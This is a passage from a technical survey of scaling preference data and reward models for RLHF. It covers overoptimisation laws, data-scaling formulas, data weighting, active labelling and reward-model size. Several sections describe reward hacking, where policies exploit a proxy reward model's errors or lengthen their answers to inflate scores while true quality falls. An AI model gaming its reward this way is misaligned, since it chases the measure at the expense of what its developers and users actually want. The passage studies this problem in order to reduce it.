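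A team could also count a response as a success whenever it beats the reference, which would let it use most of the other methods. But AERO's rule of sampling until the first success would then tend to find the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly prefers 2 per cent of bad responses to the reference, eight bad responses have a 15 per cent chance of including at least one that it wrongly prefers, and 32 have a 48 per cent chance. The update would then push the policy towards that response.

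CERO could use the variance of the scores in place of p(1 − p), but some of that variance is noise. ByteDance's results also suggest that a learned reward model's scores vary most when responses are very different. If so, CERO would give more compute to prompts whose responses have coarse differences, which ByteDance wanted to postpone.

| Method | Can it use a learned scalar reward? |
|---|---|
| Pre-PPO | Yes, if a reference response makes scores comparable |
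| Prompts from the reward model's own data | Yes, as in *Nemotron-Cascade* |
| Epoch-based filtering | Only with a cut-off that defines success |
| AERO | The smaller update could carry over, but sampling until a success is risky |
| C-GRPO | Not in its present form, which needs a checker |
| CERO | Only with a cut-off or a different measure of value |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Only with a cut-off, since it assumes rewards of 0 or 1 |

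For open-ended tasks, selecting prompts is therefore a safer first step than varying the group size. A team that trains on a mixture of tasks can still use adaptive sampling on the tasks where a checker gives the reward and keep a fixed group size for the rest.

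## How much preference data is needed, and of what kind?

Sampling more responses, choosing better prompts and training for longer help the policy score higher with the reward model. But its answers improve only as far as those scores match human judgement, and how well they match depends on the preference data. With too little data, extra compute elsewhere in the pipeline can make the answers worse, because the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

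In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a reward model with only 12 million parameters to pick the best of N answers. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge". From 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the reward-model score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward, itself a model's score, from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions are smooth enough to fit with a formula.

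### When a higher score stops helping

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against each proxy, using either Best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold reward starts at zero, the results fit

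Best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. In Best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.0, at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. Reducing β to 0.2 raises the peak to 1.25 and moves it to about 1,400 responses. A better reward model therefore makes more sampling worthwhile. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move it a long way. (The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the very start of training.)

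Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000.

In Best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A larger reward model thus helped mainly by delaying the decline.

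More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but neither coefficient followed a simple curve as the amount of data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally did so faster.

Extra passes over the same comparisons barely lowered the loss and left the gold reward unchanged. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

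Gao and colleagues also worked out what a team might gain by collecting its comparisons in stages. Suppose it retrains the reward model on fresh comparisons k times during a run, and α and β stay the same each time. The reinforcement learning formula then predicts an extra gold reward of

β d log k.

Four stages would add about 1.4βd. The paper does not test this prediction, but the reasoning is sound because fresh comparisons cover the responses the policy currently produces.

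### A formula for the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing relationship between data and gold reward. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use everything in the data, and more optimisation helps. If log M is smaller, the policy has already used everything in the data, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

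The theory behind the formula assumes that every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy has to choose a suitable response, and the M comparisons are its only information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain, and their proof has two parts.

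The first half concerns the KL divergence. The starting policy has no information about the rewards, so on average it gets an average response. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when the distribution behind it moves by a KL divergence of K. With normal rewards, it says that for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

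The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others brings an expected gain of zero. At best, then, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM random draws, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The highest draw from a normal distribution rises slowly as the number of draws increases. It averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and only about 3.9 for 10,000. This is why a large increase in data brings a small increase in reward.

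Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper limit when M and K are large. They take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once to rank them all, and have the policy choose from the top of the ranking. The conclusion also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, although averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

The formula also implies that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimise, should grow in line with log M. A team with 100 times as many comparisons can therefore allow 4.6 more units of KL divergence. In Best-of-N, KL divergence grows with log N, so the same team could choose from about 100 times as many responses.

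### How well does the formula fit?

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and made 300 pairs of responses for each. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy then chose one of N responses, with N as high as 8,192. The researchers recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any N.

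For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The results were similar when the researchers replaced Best-of-N with a reweighting of the same responses that approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

The choice between √log M and log M is less certain. For the same proxy, log M explained 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, at 95.4 per cent against 95.1. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies.

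Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by about 25 per cent, from 2.83 to 3.55, while ln M rises by 58 per cent and √M becomes ten times as large. The measured reward may have grown by a different percentage than √ln M, because each fitted curve also has a constant term.

Comparing gains along the fitted curve avoids the constant. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came by about 10,000. To gain the full amount again, a team would need a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the formula predicts little further improvement from only collecting more of the same data.

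The experiment used no human labels. In the noisy version, the researchers flipped about a third of the labels at random, with closer pairs more likely to be flipped. People also share some biases, such as favouring confident answers, and the resulting errors don't average out. The researchers didn't train a policy either. They used the proxies to choose among responses from the same model that wrote the training pairs, whereas a policy in RLHF gradually moves away from the responses its reward model was trained on. Both differences could make overoptimisation worse in practice.

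### New prompts or more responses to the same prompts?

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the first 10,000 comparisons, which brought half of the improvement, covered only about 34 prompts. An ordinary preference dataset of that size would cover thousands of prompts and might well produce a better reward model. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, adding new questions also helped more than adding solutions to the same ones.

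In the theory, the limit depends on the product pM, where M is the number of comparisons and p is how widely they apply to new prompts. Doubling p therefore helps as much as doubling M, which gives a rough idea of the value of variety. But p is a simplification, and nobody has measured it for a real dataset.

New prompts don't have to cover new subjects. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took preference pairs from online forums, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and another on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table shows how often each model chose the better response on three tests.

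| Source of the pairs | Chatbot users' choices | Correct answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

The source of the votes mattered much more than the range of subjects. The reward model trained only on mathematics predicted chatbot users' choices as well as the one trained on every board. With the same number of pairs, models trained on StackExchange votes beat those trained on Reddit votes by 3 to 17 points on all five tests that Wang and colleagues ran. StackExchange is a question-and-answer site for specialists, so its votes may depend more on whether an answer is right and less on whether it is funny.

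This result is consistent with the finding about new questions, since a mathematics board contains a huge number of different questions. It suggests that a team should prioritize finding many prompts with careful judgements over covering every topic.

### Giving each comparison a weight

Most teams can't get all their data from one good source. They have some careful labels, many casual ones and as many labels from language models as they care to pay for. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every comparison a weight, so that the reward model minimises

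w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ.

A small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set, determines the weights. The method works in four steps:

1. Set every weight to 1 and train a small reward model.
2. Calculate how its loss on the target set would change if each weight were slightly higher.
3. Raise the weights that would reduce the loss and lower the others.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

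The second step is the difficult one, because a weight affects the result through every later update. Driss and colleagues calculate this effect by differentiating through long stretches of training. Looking only one update ahead, as earlier methods did, worked much less well.

The main test used about 155,000 comparisons from Arena users for training and measured the loss on science, mathematics and coding comparisons checked by qualified people or programs. Weighting the training comparisons reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the typical probability given to the better response rose from 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, to a still modest 57 per cent. Weighting also beat methods that keep the most useful comparisons and discard the rest.

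Adding cheap synthetic labels can hurt a reward model unless the team has some way to discount the bad ones. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When all the comparisons had equal weight, the reward model did worse than one trained on the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, it did better than a model trained on either source alone.

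The method needs several complete training runs, but a team can do them with a small model. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text also worked on new comparisons, so a team doesn't have to repeat the whole process when it collects more data.

A target set takes labels that the team could otherwise use for training. Driss and colleagues tried several ways of dividing a fixed number of trusted comparisons between the two uses. At every budget, the best split kept only 250 comparisons for setting the weights and put the rest into ordinary training. They measured how well the reward models predicted preferences but did not train policies against them.

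### Which pairs are worth a label?

Weighting uses labels a team already has, while active selection chooses which pairs to label next. A common approach is to pick the pairs for which the reward model's estimates are least certain, but Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that uncertainty about the size of a preference may not matter. An estimated score gap of 3, give or take 2, already shows which response is better, whereas a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5, does not, even though the second estimate is more precise.

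Their method labels the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|.

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the second gets the label. A simplified case has d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the others with a gap of 1. Reducing all the uncertainties evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while concentrating on the undecided pair takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

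Zhao and Jun tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, requesting labels in batches of 50. The method produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. These reward models also chose better responses in Best-of-8, according to two larger reward models, although some differences were too small to be certain. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. Updating the whole model could change which pairs are informative.

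The method may also help a policy less than it helps accuracy. Undecided pairs are often close in quality, so people disagree about them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response only 52.5 per cent of the time when the true gap is 0.1. A policy also loses little by writing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers, and much more by confusing a good answer with a terrible one. Zhao and Jun leave the effect on policy training to future work. Until someone measures it, active selection is most attractive where each label needs an expert.

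### Clear preferences and slight ones

An ordinary comparison records which response a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the strength from other information, such as how many annotators agreed. It ranks comparisons from the clearest preference to the slightest and trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the paired responses follow the same order.

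With two comparisons, where s₁ is the score gap for the clearer preference and s₂ the gap for the slighter one, the training maximises

[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which keeps both gaps positive. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. If the reward model gives the clear preference a gap of 2 and the slight one a gap of 0.5, the loss is 0.78. If the gaps are swapped, it rises to 1.93. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases, because the reward model scored the right response higher each time.

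Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged every pair. Using agreement between annotators improved the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 points. It also matched the ordinary method with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements of preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

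The 30 per cent saving is in pairs, not labels. A team that collects one label per pair would have to collect several to measure agreement, and 70 pairs with four labels each need 280 labels instead of 100. The experiment does not show whether that would be better than labelling 280 different pairs once. But a team that already collects several labels for quality control can use the disagreement between them without collecting more, instead of reducing the labels to a majority vote.

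### What did millions of comparisons achieve?

The largest preference datasets combine a little human work with a lot of automatic labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training.

They first checked about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, people labelled some pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models labelled many more, guided by similar examples that people had already judged. The researchers trained a reward model on the automatic labels, tested it on the human ones, and searched for new pairs resembling those it got wrong or was unsure about. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each one it got wrong, and three for each one where it gave the right choice a probability of 0.7.

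No one checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs by hand. If the reward model from the first stage confidently agreed with an existing label, the pair stayed unchanged. Language models and a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, helped decide how to handle the rest.

The table gives average scores across seven tests of reward models.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
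|---|---|---|
| Skywork's earlier model, based on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, based on Llama 3.1 | 70B | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 |

Newer base models explain part of the improvement in the Qwen3 versions. The 3B version gives a fairer comparison because its base model comes from the same family as the two older reward models. It beat one of those two models that was more than 20 times larger. In further experiments, Liu and colleagues found that both the number of pairs and their careful selection contributed to the result.

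Their survey of earlier open reward models helps explain why there was so much room to improve. Of the 20 top-scoring models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests, so choosing data by a single benchmark can easily mislead a team.

### Where scale did not help

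*WorldPM* tested the effect of scale more directly. Wang and colleagues chose StackExchange as the best source, then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of test.

The clearest gains came on adversarial tests, in which the worse response is well written but contains an error or misses the point. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics and code, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. On subjective preferences, neither more data nor larger models consistently improved results.

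The steady gains are compatible with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because a reward model can keep getting better at predicting which of two responses is right while the response it selects from a large sample improves only slightly.

Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective result to style. As training continued, the reward model relied less on length and rich formatting, which some of the subjective tests favour. Other researchers have found the same bias in such tests, so the explanation is plausible. But forum votes may instead contain little information about what chatbot users like, in which case millions more votes would not help, however good the test.

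For RLHF, the forum data work better for pretraining a reward model than as a substitute for human preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained reward models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Pretraining on the forum data improved many results by more than 5 per cent, and the benefit was largest with the least human data. The approach therefore suits a team that can afford to collect only a few thousand labels.

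### Learning preferences from who wrote the response

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, go further and begin without any preferences. Their method, POLAR, uses responses from many language models. For one prompt, it takes two responses from the same model, A₁ and A₂, and one from a different model, B₁. The reward model learns to score A₂ as more similar to A₁ than B₁ is, by minimising

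loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁)).

The label is the name of the model that wrote each response, so a team can generate as much of this data as its compute allows. A second stage uses human rankings of three responses. The best serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to place the second-best closer to it than the worst is. During policy training, the reward for a new response is its similarity to a good reference answer, so every training prompt needs one.

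Pretraining improved predictably with scale. For reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, N, the loss on new data followed

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425).

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cut the loss by about 9 per cent, and increasing compute tenfold cut it by about 8 per cent. This loss measures how well the reward model distinguishes between policies, not how well it predicts human preferences.

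Dou and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, which shows how much the pretraining data contributed. The table gives the average score on 20 benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with 7-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward model | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 60.8 |
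| Human rankings, reference answers and pretraining | 63.2 |

Pretraining accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and the reference answers account for another point. Fine-tuning the policy on the same reference answers left its score unchanged at 56.4, so the gain did not come from the policy copying them.

The reward models without pretraining predicted human preferences nearly as well as the full version, but were clearly worse for training a policy. Most of the evidence on data weighting, active selection, preference strength and curation rests on prediction tests or Best-of-N, so it may not show which data trains a better policy. A team choosing between two datasets should train a reward model on each, train a policy, even a small one, against each reward model, and have people compare the policies' answers.

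## When is a larger reward model worth its cost?

For several years, a reward model's size appeared to make little difference to the policy. OpenAI trained every InstructGPT policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters, against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175B reward model could fit the preference data better, but its training was less stable and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In early tests, policies trained with 6B reward models were just as strong. Newer experiments with scalar reward models have found larger gains from size in some settings and almost none in others.

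### A 70B reward model that barely changed the policy

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 comparisons labeled by a language model. In Best-of-16, the larger model raised the average score by 10.3 points over a single response, and the smaller one by 5.8. The researchers then used PPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter policy, against each reward model.

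| Type of task | Before PPO | 13B reward model | 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 62.2 | 62.8 |

The larger reward model added only 0.6 points to the average. Its clearest benefit was on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where the policy scored 46 per cent before PPO, 53 with the 13B reward model and 58 with the 70B one. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate rose from 26.1 to 26.7 per cent.

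Even the mathematics result is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions. If so, a score near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The result has some support from a second experiment with an 8B policy based on Llama 3, where replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised reasoning by 3.8 points, truthfulness by 3.2 and the overall average by 0.9.

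The choice of training prompts affected how much the larger reward model helped. When the policy trained on GSM8K's training questions with a 70B reward model, it reached 62 per cent on the GSM8K test. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, probably because it was poor at scoring responses to unfamiliar prompts. A 70B reward model can also fail on a new mix of prompts. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to the Llama 3 run, the policy's average fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had scored before PPO.

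They still recommend a large reward model, but add that a 13B one does almost as well for a team short of compute.

### Where size helped more

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. They used each one to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a policy already trained with reinforcement learning on math and code. Training with the 72B reward model gave the best ArenaHard score under style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

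The 7B reward model looked much better without the adjustment for length, because the policy trained with it had learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Response lengths stayed far steadier with the 72B model. Comparing reward models on a chat benchmark without adjusting for length could therefore hide much of the benefit of a larger model.

The 72B reward model also led to about 3 per cent higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME than the 7B one, while code results differed by less than 1 per cent. This stage included no mathematics prompts, so the AIME gain was a side effect. The smaller reward models seem to have damaged skills the policy already had.

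Training against the 7B reward model was also unstable, and the best checkpoint before it collapsed came at step 350. After Wang and colleagues changed how the loss averages over tokens and limited each normalised reward to between −1 and 1, the best checkpoint came at step 950, and the ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8 (from 43.1 to 45.8 with style control). The same changes brought no benefit for a different, 8B policy trained against the 72B reward model. They take almost no compute, so they are worth trying on an unstable run before moving to a larger reward model.

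A larger reward model can help with code if it specialises in judging code. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of three sizes on correct and incorrect programs. They used each one to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and compared the results with those from two existing reward models. The policy averaged 25.0 on four coding benchmarks before training, and 37.0 after training with rewards from running tests. The Best-of-8 column shows how well each reward model selected programs written by a different, 7B policy.

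| Reward model | Parameters | Policy's average after training | Best-of-8 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (general) | 8B | 29.3 | 41.2 |
| AceCodeRM (code) | 7B | 33.2 | 40.5 |
| CodeScaler | 1.7B | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 4B | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| CodeScaler | 8B | 38.6 | 44.2 |

Increasing the CodeScaler reward model from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the policy's average score by 3.2 points. But even the smallest CodeScaler model trained a better policy than Skywork, a general reward model nearly five times its size, although Skywork had selected better programs in Best-of-8. Part of CodeScaler's advantage came from a safeguard that gave zero reward to code with invalid syntax. With the same safeguard, Skywork's policy averaged about 32.0, still 3.4 points below the smallest CodeScaler model's policy.

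The training data probably explains much of the remaining gap. Zhu and colleagues built their preference pairs from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote during an earlier reinforcement learning run, so their reward models learned from the kinds of mistakes this policy makes.

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) found that larger judges that answer in text produced better policies for answering questions about images, as Raychev and colleagues found for creative writing.

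### When a better benchmark score stops helping

Larger reward models usually score higher on reward-model benchmarks, and those scores are more useful if they predict how good the trained policy will be. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with Best-of-16 results.

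The relationship was much weaker in training. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models on Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Replacing the weakest reward models with decent ones improved the policies, but the gains then levelled off. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies if they matched the training setup. These policies scored about 60, roughly the same as a version trained on the preference pairs without a reward model.

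A weak reward model can still lead to a worse policy. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained policies with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, so size does not explain the differences in their results. On a mixed test set, the least accurate reward model chose the better response 46.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and produced the worst policy. The most accurate, at 78.2 per cent, produced the best. On helpfulness requests, however, a reward model with 71.4 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than one with 79.5 per cent.

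Malik and colleagues found that policies did much worse when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. In one case, the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tülu 3. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to hurt results. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts than the policy. The researchers advise teams to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the leading reward model itself.

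A reward model can sometimes work well without sharing the policy's base model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the final 8B policy came from Qwen3 and the 72B reward model from Qwen2.5, yet RLHF raised the ArenaHard score by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models handle unfamiliar responses better, which may be why the mismatch did little harm. They also used only prompts from the reward model's training data, which may also have helped. Nobody has yet varied the reward model's size and its match to the policy separately to see how far one can make up for the other.

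### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why a more accurate reward model may not give better training results. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but the policy update also depends on the gaps between their scores. If the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, changing the policy hardly changes its expected reward, so the training objective is nearly flat and progress is slow.

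The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which for one prompt is

variance = average of (score − mean score)²,

taken over the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same limit applies to the true quality of the responses, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

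Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four responses to the career prompt, and two reward models score them.

| Response | True quality | Accurate reward model | Reward model with more spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance | | 0.0005 | 0.085 |

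If training can adjust each response's probability separately and there is no KL penalty, the true quality initially rises at a speed of

sum of p² × (score − mean score) × (quality − mean quality),

where p is the probability of each response, here a quarter. The speed is 0.002 with the accurate reward model and 0.024 with the other. The less accurate one improves the policy about 12 times as fast, because it separates A from D clearly and its one mistake concerns two responses of similar quality.

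Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 20 would reverse this result, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models for this reason. A reward model can still have low variance after normalisation if it scores good text far above terrible text but gives similar scores to the responses that the policy actually writes.

GRPO changes the calculation because it divides the scores by each group's standard deviation. With all four responses in the group, the accurate reward model would improve the policy about 10 per cent faster than the other. But the division also enlarges noise, so under GRPO the spread of the scores matters mainly relative to their errors.

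To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. They used a public reward model as the gold reward. They then trained five reward models of the same size on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback.

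| | Only the policy's responses | Half and half | Only UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% |

The researchers also included a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A measure that combined accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have low variance, so their exact values mean little.

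Accuracy matters more as training continues. In the first couple of passes, some of the less accurate reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, their benefit levelled off sooner and could turn into a loss. High reward variance also did not make up for low accuracy in a test with public reward models. A 2-billion-parameter model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, without a matching rise in the gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

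The theory gives a plausible reason why Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped Best-of-N a lot and PPO only a little. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however close the scores are. But Ivison and colleagues did not report the reward variance, and Razin and colleagues did not vary reward model size in their main experiment. A team therefore has to measure whether a larger reward model separates its policy's responses more or less clearly.

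### Setting the gain against the cost

The table compares the gains with the extra arithmetic per response. It uses the earlier operation counts for GRPO with 1,000-token responses. But Ivison and colleagues used PPO, whose value model makes the percentage increase smaller. The scores come from different tests, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Study | Policy | Reward model | Extra arithmetic | Change in the policy's score |
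|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 8B | 1.7B to 8B | 15% | 3.2 points on coding |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B | 9B to 32B | 43% | 1.6 points on tests with definite answers |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B | 13B to 70B | 73% | 0.6 points across six types of task |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 7B to 72B | 155% | About 3 per cent on AIME, under 1 per cent on code |

Enlarging the reward model gave the best return when the model was much smaller than the policy and specialised in the task. It gave the lowest return on a broad mix of tasks, where mathematics scores improved but most others hardly changed. The evidence for chat is mixed, since a larger reward model helped on ArenaHard under style control but added little on AlpacaEval 2, and Hou and colleagues' larger reward model did worse on AlignBench.

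The extra arithmetic can be much smaller for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues' reward model takes only the final answer as input, not the reasoning before it. If a 7B policy writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, replacing a 7B reward model with a 72B one adds about 17 per cent to the arithmetic.

Training a reward model on one preference pair takes as much compute as scoring six responses of the same length. *Nemotron-Cascade* used 82,000 pairs, which took as much compute as scoring 492,000 responses. Its main RLHF runs had about 800 steps with 1,024 responses per step, or about 819,000 responses, so training the reward model added about 60 per cent to the compute for scoring. In a run that samples only one response for each preference pair, training the reward model would take six times as much compute as using it. A large reward model is therefore easier to justify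 for a long run, or for several runs that share it. Long runs also gain more from a large reward model, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models delay overoptimisation.

Before a full run, a team can score several of the policy's responses to each of a few hundred prompts with both the smaller and the larger reward model, and ask people to compare some of the same responses. If the larger model doesn't agree with people more often or separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, the budget is probably better spent on preference data from the current policy.

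## Should the reward model reason before it gives a verdict?

A scalar reward model uses the same compute on every response of a given length, so a team can give it more only by making it larger. A generative reward model, or judge, writes its verdict as text, so it can also use more compute by reasoning longer before the verdict, or by judging the same response several times and taking a vote. Both methods usually make verdicts more accurate, but it is much less certain that they produce a better policy. Two studies from 2026 trained policies with reasoning judges and with judges that only answer, and found opposite results about which kind was better.

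### From a written verdict to a reward

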